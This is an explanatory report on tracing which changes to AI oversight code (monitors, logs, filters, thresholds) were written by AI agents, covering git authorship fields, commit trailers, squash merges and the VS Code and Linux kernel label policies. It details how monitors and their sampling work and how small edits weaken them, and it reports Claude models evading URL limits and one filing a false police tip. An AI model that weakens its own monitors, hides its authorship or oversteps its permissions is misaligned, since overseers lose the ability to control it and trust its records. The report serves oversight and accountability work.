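# Attributing changes in oversight code to AI agents

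## Oversight code and how changes to it are recorded

Oversight code is the software, including its settings, that a company uses to monitor, log, filter or restrict what its AI systems do. Much of it exists because of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and act along the way by running commands, editing files or opening web pages. Each of these actions is a tool call, in which the model writes a request and ordinary software carries it out. Another program can inspect the request before it is carried out and stop it if necessary.

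Companies that build AI also use AI agents to write software. A coding agent reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and may commit its changes, which records them in the project's history. Unless the company bars it from certain files, the agent can edit oversight code like any other code. How much oversight code AI systems have written depends on which files and settings one counts, and anyone measuring it has to rely on the traces that changes leave behind.

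### Monitors, log pipelines and safety filters

A monitor watches what an agent does. Anthropic built one in the summer of 2026, after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the monitor is a classifier (a model that sorts its input into categories) that detects attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it flags an attempt, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

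A safety filter screens the text that passes between a user and a model. Anthropic's generally released models run with classifiers on their inputs and outputs that block prohibited activity, such as developing malware. Testers who need to measure a model's full capabilities use a version with these filters reduced, so someone has to set how strong the filters are.

Log pipelines, which get less attention, record each step an agent takes and store the record where someone can find it later. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which the company opened to business customers on November 23, 2026, contains one. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the software transfers inputs and outputs to storage that the customer controls and deletes its temporary copies. When the monitoring flags a risk, the customer's security team gets a report with the category of harm and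 the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. A fault in the transfer step would leave the team with identifiers but no transcripts.

Code that selects what goes into a log is also oversight code. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. They argue that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call, storing and processing the records becomes impractically expensive. So the bank will leave some of them out.

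### Why settings and prompts count

A change to oversight code can be a single word in a settings file. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, gives a clear example. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier against biological-weapons misuse did not run on the system through which contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people and 133 million conversations passed through that system. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document, traces the failure to one switch for internal testing. The switch turned off both the blocking and the tags that the classifier would have written into the logs, so reviewers had no tags to search for.

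The conversations survived, and Anthropic later had a newer model scan them. Staff read 62 of the conversations it flagged as high-risk, excluding those from deliberate attack tests, and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. This is reassuring about the harm but less so about the switch, because even a perfect classifier program would have made no difference.

Thresholds and rules can have the same kind of effect. *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a monitor for coding agents sold by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. On the default setting, a list of fixed rules first approves or denies 55% of actions outright. A cheap language model then screens the rest and escalates about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. Users can add their own rules to the list. An overly broad approval rule, which might be only one line long, would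 approve actions before either model checked them.

An AI monitor is a language model, and part of its logic is in its prompt, the plain-English instructions on what to look for. Anthropic asks the outside organisations that test its models to give their monitors the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries for each exercise. If someone deletes a sentence from the prompt, the monitor may let through an action it would previously have flagged, even though the model and program are unchanged. A count of changes to oversight code that covers only program files would miss this edit.

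Whether code counts as oversight code depends on what it does, not which folder it is in. Anthropic limits the length of the addresses that some of its web-fetching tools accept, to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that several Claude models got around the limit with free link-shortening services. The limit is oversight code because it restricts what an agent can do, even though someone sorting files by name would probably put it under "tools". The settings of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs, are oversight code for the same reason. A filter that removes documents from training data is not, because it affects what a model learns and doesn't monitor or restrain the model at work. The trained weights of a classifier are also excluded, since nobody writes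 them line by line, but the setting that selects which classifier to run is included.

### Anthropic's two-stage monitoring

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its internal AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the fullest account. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action they proposed before it ran, usually within seconds. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or a little over 21,000 in total.

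An offline system then reviews transcripts of the agents' completed actions. It cannot prevent those actions, but it can detect behaviour that develops slowly or across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human. Business Today reports that the system flags one to two transcripts per thousand. If both figures describe the same traffic, the system reviews about 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and a person sees one in every one to two million.

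So software does nearly all of the monitoring, and each of those ratios depends on code and settings that somebody wrote, such as the sampling rate. In a reading of the August risk report, ai.rud.is (2026) lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the offline monitors covered: all of the model's extended reasoning from common agent set-ups, 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents, and 5% of another category. These rates may no longer hold, because Anthropic has since announced, at the end of August, that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

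It is harder to tell how well the system works. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists the measures Anthropic proposes for the whole industry: how much agent activity a company monitors, how long review takes and how often agents get flagged. A block rate of one in 47,000 would be equally consistent with well-behaved agents and with a monitor that misses most of what it should catch. Companies test for the latter with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts containing harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often a flagged one passes the later filters and reaches a human reviewer. This omission matters because there are 100,000 flags a week and only 50 human reviews.

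The system also changes quickly. On July 18 a Claude model working through example tasks on random web pages sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, according to Search Engine Journal. The company has since cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and Infobae's *Anthropic desconectó a sus agentes de IA de internet* (2026) lists further measures: tools to detect and block such behaviour, central infrastructure for internal agents and more frequent use of safety classifiers. These measures all require new or altered oversight code.

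Who writes oversight code matters because AI systems may be writing the code that monitors them. Anthropic's agents do engineering work, and writing monitoring software is a form of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, by the company's own count, and that human review has become the bottleneck. The same month, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that how people secure and monitor AI systems will matter much more if those systems become able to build their own successors.

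### One change on its way through git

Most software teams keep their code in git, a version-control system that stores a project's history as a series of commits. Suppose that a monitor gives every proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks those above 0.80. Engineers complain about false alarms, and one of them, Maria Lind, decides to raise the limit to 0.90. She works on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version alone, and edits one line of a settings file. Then she commits the edit. Git can display the result roughly like this:

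```
commit 7c1e09b4...
Author:     Maria Lind <maria@example.com>
AuthorDate: Mon Sep 14 10:02:11 2026
Commit:     Maria Lind <maria@example.com>
CommitDate: Mon Sep 14 10:02:11 2026

    Raise block threshold to reduce false alarms

-block_threshold: 0.80
+block_threshold: 0.90
```

The string at the top is an identifier that git computes from the contents of the commit, including the names and message. Changing any field later produces a different identifier. This guards against tampering but not against a field that was wrong from the start. The commit also has no field that records whether Lind typed the new line or a coding agent produced it.

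Lind next uploads her branch to a hosting service such as GitHub and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her commits into the main codebase. Colleagues read the changed lines and may ask for corrections, which she adds as further commits. Software can also review the changes. Anthropic runs an automated review of infrastructure code before it merges, and the table of contents of its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists pull-request monitoring separately from monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Once a reviewer approves, someone merges the pull request. The new limit takes effect when her company next deploys the monitor's settings.

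### Author, committer and message

Git stores the names of both an author and a committer because the person who makes a change is not always the one who puts it into the repository, the project's store of code and history. *Two persons involved in a git commit, in github* (The long way through Software Craftsmanship, 2016) repeats an example from the programmer Manuel Doninger. He contributed to a project but did not have permission to upload to it directly, so his changes listed him as the author and a member of the project's team as the committer.

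Git's own history has many commits whose author and committer differ. One example is Hubbs (2019), in *config*. Its author is William Hubbs, and its committer is Junio C Hamano, who entered the change about an hour and a half after Hubbs made it. The commit lets users configure the author and the committer separately for each repository.

Both names come from settings on the machine where someone runs the commit command. According to Git's documentation, the general settings `user.name` and `user.email` fill both fields, more specific settings for author or committer override them, and environment variables (values that a user or script sets for a session) override those. Most people use only the general settings, and brian m. carlson, in a patch to the documentation, recommends this for anyone who doesn't need something more complex. So if a coding agent runs the commit command on Lind's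 computer and nobody has configured anything else, the commit has Lind's name in both fields.

According to Git's manual, a user can also override the author of a single commit with the `--author` option, giving a name and an email address in angle brackets. A reply in the git mailing list thread *`git commit` with the `--author` option* explains that any value is allowed as long as it has the right form. Lind could enter the name of a colleague or a coding agent, and git would accept either. This has honest uses, such as committing a patch that a colleague emailed her. But the author field holds a claim by whoever ran the command, and git does not check it.

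The commit message is free text, so its writer can explain the change at length or just write "fix". Git can also read the message from a file, which makes it easy for a script or an agent to supply one.

### What a merge keeps

Suppose Lind's pull request has grown to five commits by the time her colleagues approve it, three made by a coding agent under its own name and two by Lind. The merge option determines what the main history shows. GitHub's *pull request merges* explains that an ordinary merge commit preserves the full history of the branch, including review fixes and intermediate work, so all five commits remain with their original authors. The "squash and merge" option combines them into one new commit.

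Teams like squash merges because they keep the history short, with one entry for each finished piece of work. But squashing makes attribution harder because it replaces the five commits with one that has a single author field, so the main branch no longer shows which lines came from the agent and which from Lind. The new commit message may include the old ones, if the project's settings copy them over and the person who merges does not delete them. The original commits usually remain visible on the pull request's GitHub page, where an investigator can still tell the agent's three commits from Lind's two.

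Git records only what people keep in it. Many companies keep switches and thresholds in a separate configuration service so that staff can change them immediately, without releasing new software. The prompt for an AI monitor may be stored in a database. If Lind had raised her limit in a configuration service, there would be no commit or pull request. The only record would be an entry in the service's log, if someone had turned logging on.

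## What it means for an AI to have written a change

Git would list Lind as both author and committer whether she typed the new threshold herself or had a coding agent do it. Deciding whether an AI wrote the change requires finding out what happened on her computer and choosing which part of the work counts as writing it, because the word "author" covers several jobs that one programmer used to do alone.

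### Five roles in one change

When the block threshold was raised from 0.80 to 0.90, someone had the idea, someone produced the text of the new line, someone committed it, and someone reviewed it. Someone is also accountable if the monitor then lets a harmful action through. Before coding agents, Lind would have had the idea, typed the line and committed it herself, so it rarely mattered which of these made her the author.

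Coding agents split the roles between people and software. An agent can write and commit a change that was Lind's idea. If she asks only for fewer false alarms and the agent chooses to alter the threshold, the idea is the agent's too. Software can also review the change. People and companies remain accountable for it, because nobody can dismiss or sue a language model.

### Why the text decides

A change is AI-written if an AI system produced most of its merged text, regardless of who requested, reviewed or committed it. The definition is based on merged text because an agent's draft has no effect until it reaches the main codebase, and it may change considerably before then. The definition covers all AI systems, not just coding agents, so text pasted from a chatbot or accepted from autocomplete also counts.

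One could instead call whoever directed the work the author, much as people credit a house to its architect, but this requires a rule for how detailed the direction must be. The approach has some appeal for oversight code, because if people decide every threshold and rule, it may not matter much who types them. In practice, the amount of direction varies widely. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes uses that range from "vibe coding", with little or no supervision, to work in which a developer approves individual tool calls. It also cites an observation of 19 developers using Cursor, an AI code editor, in which some tried to hand the agent their entire task and others gave it one subtask at a time. Both ways of working can leave identical lines in the repository, so an investigator would need the conversations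 to tell them apart. A lenient rule would attribute almost every change to a human, since a person set nearly every agent to work at some point.

Defining the author as whoever is responsible for a change gives a much clearer answer, but not a useful one. The AI-written share of oversight code would be zero at every company, however much of that code agents produced. Responsibility still needs its own record, and the Linux kernel project keeps one by requiring a person's sign-off in addition to the label for an AI tool's assistance.

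The best reason to attribute a change to whoever wrote its text is that faults can enter as the code is written. Suppose Lind asks an agent to stop a log pipeline from storing duplicate entries, and the agent's code also discards every entry with an empty user field. The agent introduced the gap in the logs while carrying out a harmless idea, and a reviewer who checks only whether the duplicates are gone will miss it. There may be a further risk when a model writes the monitor for models like itself, since a model that overlooks some type of attack could well write a monitor that overlooks it too.

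It is also easier to trace who wrote a change than who thought of it. A coding tool can log each edit it makes, but there is usually no record of who first suggested raising a threshold, particularly if they did so in conversation.

Even so, the facts can stay in dispute. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li et al., 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, while the contributor said that AI tools had only provided autocompletion. Which of them was right would decide the attribution if authorship depended on who directed the work. If it depends on who produced the text, the tool doesn't matter, only how many of the lines came from a model. That question has a factual answer, but the public evidence doesn't settle it.

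The drawback of this definition is that the label doesn't show who made the decisions. A company whose staff dictate every threshold could report the same AI-written share as one whose agents choose them all.

### Five ways to change one threshold

A one-line edit is a hard test for the definition, because there is so little text in it.

Suppose Lind tells the agent to raise the block threshold to 0.90, and the agent edits the file. The change is clearly AI-written under the definition, though many people will resist this because Lind chose the only digits that changed. The agent still had to find the right file and setting. If the monitor has separate thresholds for warnings and blocking, or takes 90 instead of 0.90, the agent can get the line wrong while following the instruction exactly.

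In the reverse case, the agent studies a month of false alarms and recommends 0.90, and Lind edits the line in the file. The change is human-written, again because she produced the line and the agent supplied only a value. This verdict is also clear if she took only the number. If the agent printed the complete line, `block_threshold: 0.90`, and she copied it into the file, the verdict depends on a convention. The sensible one is that copying a line, by pasting or retyping it, doesn't make someone its writer. Otherwise a developer could turn a thousand lines of chatbot output into human work by pasting them. By the same convention, if Lind dictates an entire line character for character, the line is hers even though the agent types it.

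In a third version, the agent writes a script that calculates the threshold from recent scores and puts the result in the settings file. The script is AI-written if it gets merged. The settings line is less obvious, since neither Lind nor the model wrote "0.90". But agents often edit files by running commands, and a script that runs once is just a long command, so it makes sense to treat its output as the agent's text. If the script instead recalculates the threshold every night, counting each new value as an AI-written change would add 365 changes a year for one piece of agent work. It would be better to count the script once and leave out its routine output.

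Lind might also rewrite half of the agent's draft. Suppose the agent sets the threshold to 0.95 and adds a three-line comment explaining why. Lind changes the number to 0.90 and rewrites one line of the comment. If any line she altered counts as hers, she and the agent each wrote two of the four merged lines. The agent didn't write most of them, so the change is human-written, but only just. If she had left the whole comment alone, the change would have been AI-written, even with the same threshold in force. Any cut-off will produce cases like this, and the result also depends on whether one counts lines, characters or commits.

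Finally, the agent may only move the settings file to another folder. It has written no new text, so the lines in the file keep their original authorship, though a careless count could wrongly treat them all as new. The count needs a convention for whether to include moves, because "most of the merged text" has no meaning when there is no new text. It is reasonable to leave pure moves out of the AI-written share, but somebody should still list them. If the monitor looks for its settings in the old folder and uses a default when it finds nothing, the move changes the monitor's threshold even though the number in the file stays the same.

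### Anthropic's scale of AI involvement

Anthropic publishes a figure that readers could easily mistake for an AI-written share. The figure uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. The title refers to O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Epoch AI divided AI research and development (R&D) into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The table condenses Epoch AI's definitions and applies each one to the threshold change.

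| Level | What the AI does | The threshold change at this level | Who produces the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Lind does everything herself | Lind |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example with lookups | A chatbot tells her what the setting is called | Lind |
| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives | The agent tabulates false alarms; she picks 0.90 and edits the file | Lind |
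| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | She picks 0.90; the agent edits the file and runs the tests | The agent |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, under supervision | She asks for fewer false alarms; the agent investigates and raises the threshold; she approves | The agent |
| AL5 | Works end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent notices the false alarms, raises the threshold and deploys it | The agent |

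Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, presents the company's R&D Automation Index as a measure of how much of AI R&D the AI itself performs. In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work was at AL4, the "leads" level, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work was at AL5, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, where the AI works under close direction.

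The last column of the table shows why none of these figures measures how much of the text the agent wrote. The agent writes the same line at every level from AL3 to AL5, but how much Lind decides and checks changes. The scale combines several of the five roles in one number: who had the idea, who produced the result and who reviewed it. Combining them suits the scale's purpose. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic wants the measurements to show how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor with full autonomy, and supervision matters more to that question than who typed the code.

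An agent can also lead the work on a change that a human writes. If an agent investigates the false alarms, tests several thresholds and recommends 0.90, it has arguably led the task, even if Lind makes the one-line edit herself. The work would then be at AL4, but the change would be human-written.

Anthropic's other figures are consistent with this reading. Anthropic says Claude writes about 80% of the company's code, roughly three times the share of R&D work that it leads. The comparison is loose because the two figures were published three months apart and measure different things. AI R&D includes work that may produce no code, such as watching a training run for problems. Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and not just the codebase. The ratings also require judgement, and Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective".

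Staff may have given Claude broader tasks and fewer instructions, so the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't mean that it wrote 26 times as much code. The scale would still be useful next to a text label if it were applied to oversight code alone, because it would help to distinguish a company whose staff dictate thresholds from one whose agents choose them.

### When an agent's draft changes before the merge

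Most real changes are longer than Lind's, and people and agents often both work on them. The best-known figure comes from Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. They searched GitHub for pull requests with the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" in the description, opened between February 24, 2025, when Anthropic released the tool, and April 30. They matched these with pull requests the same developers had made in the same projects without such help, which gave them 567 of each kind from 157 open-source projects.

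The projects merged 475 of the Claude Code pull requests, or 83.8%, compared with 91.0% of the human ones. Of those 475, 54.9% were merged as submitted, and the other 45.1%, about 214, needed changes first. Revision is a normal part of review, and developers also revised 41.5% of the merged human pull requests. The size of the revisions did not differ significantly between the two groups. Among the revisions to the agent's work, 47.7% fixed bugs, 29.0% updated documentation, 27.1% restructured code and 23.4% tidied its style, and some did several of these.

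The 45.1% may include revisions that the agent wrote, because a reviewer who finds a bug can tell the agent to fix it instead of editing the code by hand. Watanabe and colleagues present the revisions as evidence of human oversight, and they show one case in which developers added several commits to improve Claude's code. Horikawa and colleagues cite one study in which people guided agents and enforced project conventions more often than they edited the code directly, and another in which human developers made most of the later changes to files that agents had generated. People may therefore do more of the editing themselves after the merge.

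The sample also covers only pull requests that disclosed the use of Claude Code in its first two months, and the tool's models have improved greatly since. The rate for oversight code inside an AI company could be much higher or lower today.

Even as a rough guide, the figure shows how weak a yes-or-no label can be. Suppose someone marks all 475 merged pull requests as AI-written because of the phrase in their descriptions. If Claude Code wrote the whole first version of each, the label is right for the 261 that nobody revised, but for the other 214 it describes only the first version. Without comparing the first versions with the merged text, one can say only that between 55% and 100% of the 475 are AI-written. The true share is probably near the top of that range, because bug fixes and style corrections rarely replace half of a change, but the label can't confirm this.

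The opposite error is also possible. A developer may open a pull request without any such phrase and then have an agent rewrite most of it in response to review comments. A single pull request may also combine different kinds of work. Watanabe and colleagues classified a sample of the merged pull requests by purpose and found that 39.9% of the agent's had more than one, against 12.2% of the human ones. A common pairing was a new feature with its tests. If Lind writes a new blocking rule and an agent writes forty lines of tests for it, the whole pull request counts as AI-written, although she wrote the part that restrains other agents. Labelling each commit separately would help if the project doesn't squash them.

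A majority rule also hides the proportions. If the agent wrote 60% of the text in each of ten changes, the AI-written share would be 100%, but if it wrote 40% of each, the share would be zero. A third label, "mixed", could identify these cases by covering changes in which the agent and humans each wrote at least a quarter of the text. The label would still not show who wrote the line containing the threshold, so somebody has to trace individual lines for the settings that matter most.

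## Labels in commit messages

The simplest record of an AI's part in a change is a line of text in the commit message. Researchers who count agents' work on GitHub rely heavily on these lines. Horikawa and colleagues attributed 169,761 commits to five coding agents, and for 141,034 of them (83%), the evidence was a line crediting Claude as co-author. Such a line is easy to add or delete, so its value as evidence depends on who or what added it and whether the message was changed afterwards.

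### How a trailer works

A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message with a fixed form: a key, a colon and a value. Suppose Lind has a coding agent raise the block threshold and commit the edit, and the agent labels its work. The message might look like this:

```
Raise block threshold to reduce false alarms

Most actions that scored between 0.80 and 0.90 last month
turned out to be harmless.

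Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
Signed-off-by: Maria Lind <maria@example.com>
```

The last two lines are trailers. Git has no separate field for them, so it finds them by their position and form: it takes the last paragraph of the message and checks whether the lines look like pairs of keys and values. A script can then ask for one key across the whole history of a file. This command lists every commit that touched the monitor's settings, with any co-authors:

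```
git log --format='%h %(trailers:key=Co-authored-by,valueonly)' -- monitor/settings.yaml
```

Searching the full text of the messages with `git log --grep` finds a label anywhere in a message, but it also finds sentences such as "Undo the change Claude suggested". The stricter method can miss trailers if someone has typed a closing remark below them.

An investigator has to know what to look for. Robbes and colleagues compiled search patterns for more than thirty tools and counted the matches on GitHub on October 20, 2025. The address `noreply@anthropic.com` appeared in about 2.7 million commits, but about 2,300 used `claude@anthropic.com` and 314 used `assistant@anthropic.com`. Searching for names is riskier than searching for addresses, since a developer may be called Claude or Devin. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for traces of coding agents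 behind fixes for published security flaws. Their rules matched 498 security advisories, but they had to discard 29 because of confusion with human names.

### Who adds the label

Programmers used the `Co-authored-by` trailer to credit colleagues who had worked on a commit before coding agents existed, and AI tools later adopted it. `Assisted-by`, which the Linux kernel project chose for its contributors, credits a tool without calling it an author. A "Generated by" line is usually an ordinary sentence, like the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" that Watanabe and colleagues searched for, so a program that reads only trailers will skip it. They found the phrase in pull-request descriptions, which GitHub stores outside the git history, so cloning the repository doesn't copy them.

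A person can type the label by hand, or an editor such as Visual Studio Code can add it automatically when making the commit. A coding agent that writes its own commit messages can also include the label if instructed to. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who maintains a tool for handling kernel patches, reports that it is easy to teach an agent to do this.

A code editor that labels commits automatically applies the same rule every time, so a bad rule produces thousands of identical errors. When an agent adds the label, a language model generates it and may leave it out if a developer asks for a one-line message. A person may forget to add the label, or prefer not to mention the AI's help.

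It also makes little sense to rely on an agent to label its own changes to oversight code when the worry is that it might quietly weaken a monitor. A label added by separate software is better, provided the agent can't change that software's settings.

### Tools let users change or remove the label

Most of the major tools make the label optional. According to Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn off its trailer. If Lind's company replaced Claude's line with `Assisted-by: LLM`, all of the agent's commits would still have a label, but a search for "Claude" wouldn't find them.

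Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, gained an attribution setting in early 2026. Before then, labels were a poor guide to how much Codex was used. In their October 2025 count, Robbes and colleagues found only 305 commits with the address `codex@openai.com`, against about 2.1 million matches for branch names beginning with `codex/`. Anyone comparing tools by commit labels alone would have concluded that hardly anyone used Codex. An increase in Codex labels during 2026 could come from the new setting even if use did not increase.

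Some of these settings are visible in the repository. Robbes and colleagues note that teams often keep an agent's configuration files there, and that some of the options control how the agent is identified in commits. If Lind's team does this, the file's history shows when somebody turned the label off, and an investigator can treat the commits before and after that date differently. A setting on Lind's own computer leaves no such record.

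### How Visual Studio Code's default changed

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, shows how much a default can matter. Version 1.110, released on March 4, 2026, added a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor`, which controls whether the editor adds a trailer naming Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, to commit messages. The setting was off by default. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, announced it two days after the release, in one line at the end of a list of smaller updates.

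In April, Courtney Webster, a Microsoft product manager, submitted pull request 310226, which changed the default from `off` to `all`. According to Rudra, who covered the episode for a Linux news site, Microsoft merged it on April 16 without a release note. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.117* (2026), dated April 22, does not list the change among its highlights. Users found out from their own commits. In the Hacker News thread *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, one developer reported getting the Copilot line after autocomplete changed a single variable name. The user who started the thread, adithyassekhar, traced the label to a typo fix accepted from an inline suggestion.

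The next version narrowed the rule. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026), dated April 29, presented co-authoring by default for chat and agent work as new. In a brief test of that version, heise's *WTF* found the default set to `chatAndAgent`, which should exclude autocomplete. Microsoft then merged another pull request, number 313931, to undo the change. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* dates the reversal to version 1.119, which came out on May 6. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026) does not mention the reversal.

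| Version | Release date (2026) | Default | When the editor names Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | March 4 | `off` | Only if the user turns the setting on |
| 1.117 | April 22 | `all` | After any use of Copilot, including autocomplete |
| 1.118 | April 29 | `chatAndAgent` | After chat or agent edits |
| 1.119 | May 6 | `off` | Only if the user turns the setting on |

Some of the labels were false. Several users told Microsoft that the editor had credited Copilot when they hadn't used it, and It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft!* reports that the line appeared even with Copilot disabled. Heise describes users who deleted the line from their message and found it restored in the published commit. A Microsoft developer, quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*, said that the company had wanted to support something some customers expected and that many similar tools do the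 same. One user complained in the same article that a false label could make it look as if they had used an AI tool their employer hadn't approved.

The variable name and the typo fix involve a different kind of error, because Copilot did take part in those commits and the label accurately recorded its use. But if the developer wrote the rest of the change, treating the label as proof of AI authorship would misclassify human-written work.

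These commits are still in their projects' histories. Removing a false label would give that commit and every later one a new identifier, and few teams will disrupt a shared history to fix one line. A chart of Copilot labels by month could therefore show a jump in late April 2026 and a fall in May even if nobody had changed how they worked. Anyone counting labels on oversight code from that period should separate the ones that name Copilot and check them against other evidence. These dates are approximate because Microsoft releases new versions gradually and some people update late.

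### The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag

The Linux kernel project has a written policy on AI labels, and its developers have argued about it in public. The policy began with a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, that contributors should disclose their use of tools, and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, offered to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it.

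His draft, Levin, *[PATCH v2] docs*, adds a notice to the kernel's documentation telling any language model that reads it to follow the new rules before contributing. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merged the policy on February 10, 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, and it shipped with Linux 7.0.

The policy treats responsibility and assistance separately. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a `Signed-off-by` line, because that line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code and only a human can legally do so. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The second line, `Assisted-by`, was to name the AI tool and the model version, followed by any specialised analysis tools. The policy's own example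 was:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Coccinelle and sparse are programs that search code for errors. Contributors were not supposed to list basic tools such as editors and compilers.

Contributors may not know about a rule that appears in only one document. Corbet, in *[PATCH] docs*, pointed out that the kernel now required people to disclose coding assistants but that its main guide to submitting patches didn't mention this. Jonathan Corbet maintains the kernel's documentation, and his patch added a short pointer to the rule. If a contributor had followed only the main guide before then, a missing tag on their patch wouldn't show whether they had used AI.

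By July 2026 some developers wanted to change the tag. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued that naming models gave free advertising to proprietary software companies and told reviewers little or nothing useful. He proposed replacing the name and version with a single word:

```
Assisted-by: LLM
```

An earlier version, Brauner, *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, noted that the short tag would still alert reviewers who want to check AI-generated work especially carefully.

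Others cared more about what the AI had done. In an exchange quoted in Stoakes (2026), Laurent Pinchart favoured adding a comment after the tag, such as "generate some test cases", and thought most people in the discussion considered this the most important information. Ryabitsev had already tried his own format, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which would be more useful for attribution than either official version. Neither the original tag nor Brauner's replacement distinguishes a patch written entirely by AI from one where AI wrote a single test, so neither can show that a change was AI-written.

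On July 22 Corbet posted Brauner's patch for a final round of comments. In the message, Corbet (2026), *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, he wrote that he was nervous about applying it because he didn't think it was his role to set such a policy, and he asked whether the kernel's Technical Advisory Board, where the document originated, agreed. He also said that at least one maintainer was removing `Assisted-by` tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter tag would stop this. Two developers had approved the patch by July 24, and one of them said he was fine either way.

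It is unclear whether the project adopted it. A copy of the policy dated November 5, 2026 still prohibits agents from signing off, but it contains neither the old `Assisted-by` format nor the new one. The rule may have moved to the separate guidelines on AI-generated content that the policy mentions. The kernel did adopt the longer tag in February, and the ban on AI sign-offs remained in place after the July debate.

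A maintainer who strips the tags affects attribution more than the tags' wording does. Kernel maintainers each look after a part of the code and decide what enters it, so one person's habit can remove the labels from a whole area. A count of labels would then show no AI assistance there. An investigator can sometimes check for this, because kernel developers submit patches by email and some commits, including the one Corbet prepared from Brauner's patch, have a `Message-ID` trailer that identifies the original email. The investigator can look up that email and see whether the contributor's version had a tag.

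Brauner's case for dropping model names is also weaker for oversight code than for an operating system. A monitor may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it, so the people responsible for the monitor would want to know which model wrote it and which models it watches. They could not learn this from `Assisted-by: LLM`. A company that uses several models would do better to keep the name and version, and could add Ryabitsev's list of tasks.

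### How squash merges lose labels

A label can also disappear without anyone objecting to it. Suppose Lind's pull request has five commits, and the agent's three each end with a `Co-authored-by` line. A squash merge keeps those lines only if the new commit message includes them. If the person who merges keeps the title and deletes the rest of the message to tidy up, the main history shows one commit by Lind with no sign of the agent.

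Copying the old messages solves only part of the problem. When software pastes five messages one after another, the trailers from the first four end up in the middle of the new message, where git no longer parses them as trailers, although a text search still finds them. Segal and colleagues count attribution retained in squashed commits as evidence, so some labels clearly survive.

Labels that survive a squash merge can overstate the AI's part. If Lind's two commits add 100 lines to a blocking rule and the agent's three add 20 lines of tests, a single `Co-authored-by` line applies to all 120 lines after the merge. A count that treats every labelled commit as AI-written would credit the agent with a rule it didn't write. Without the label, the count would miss the agent's 20 lines but correctly classify the change as a whole as human-written.

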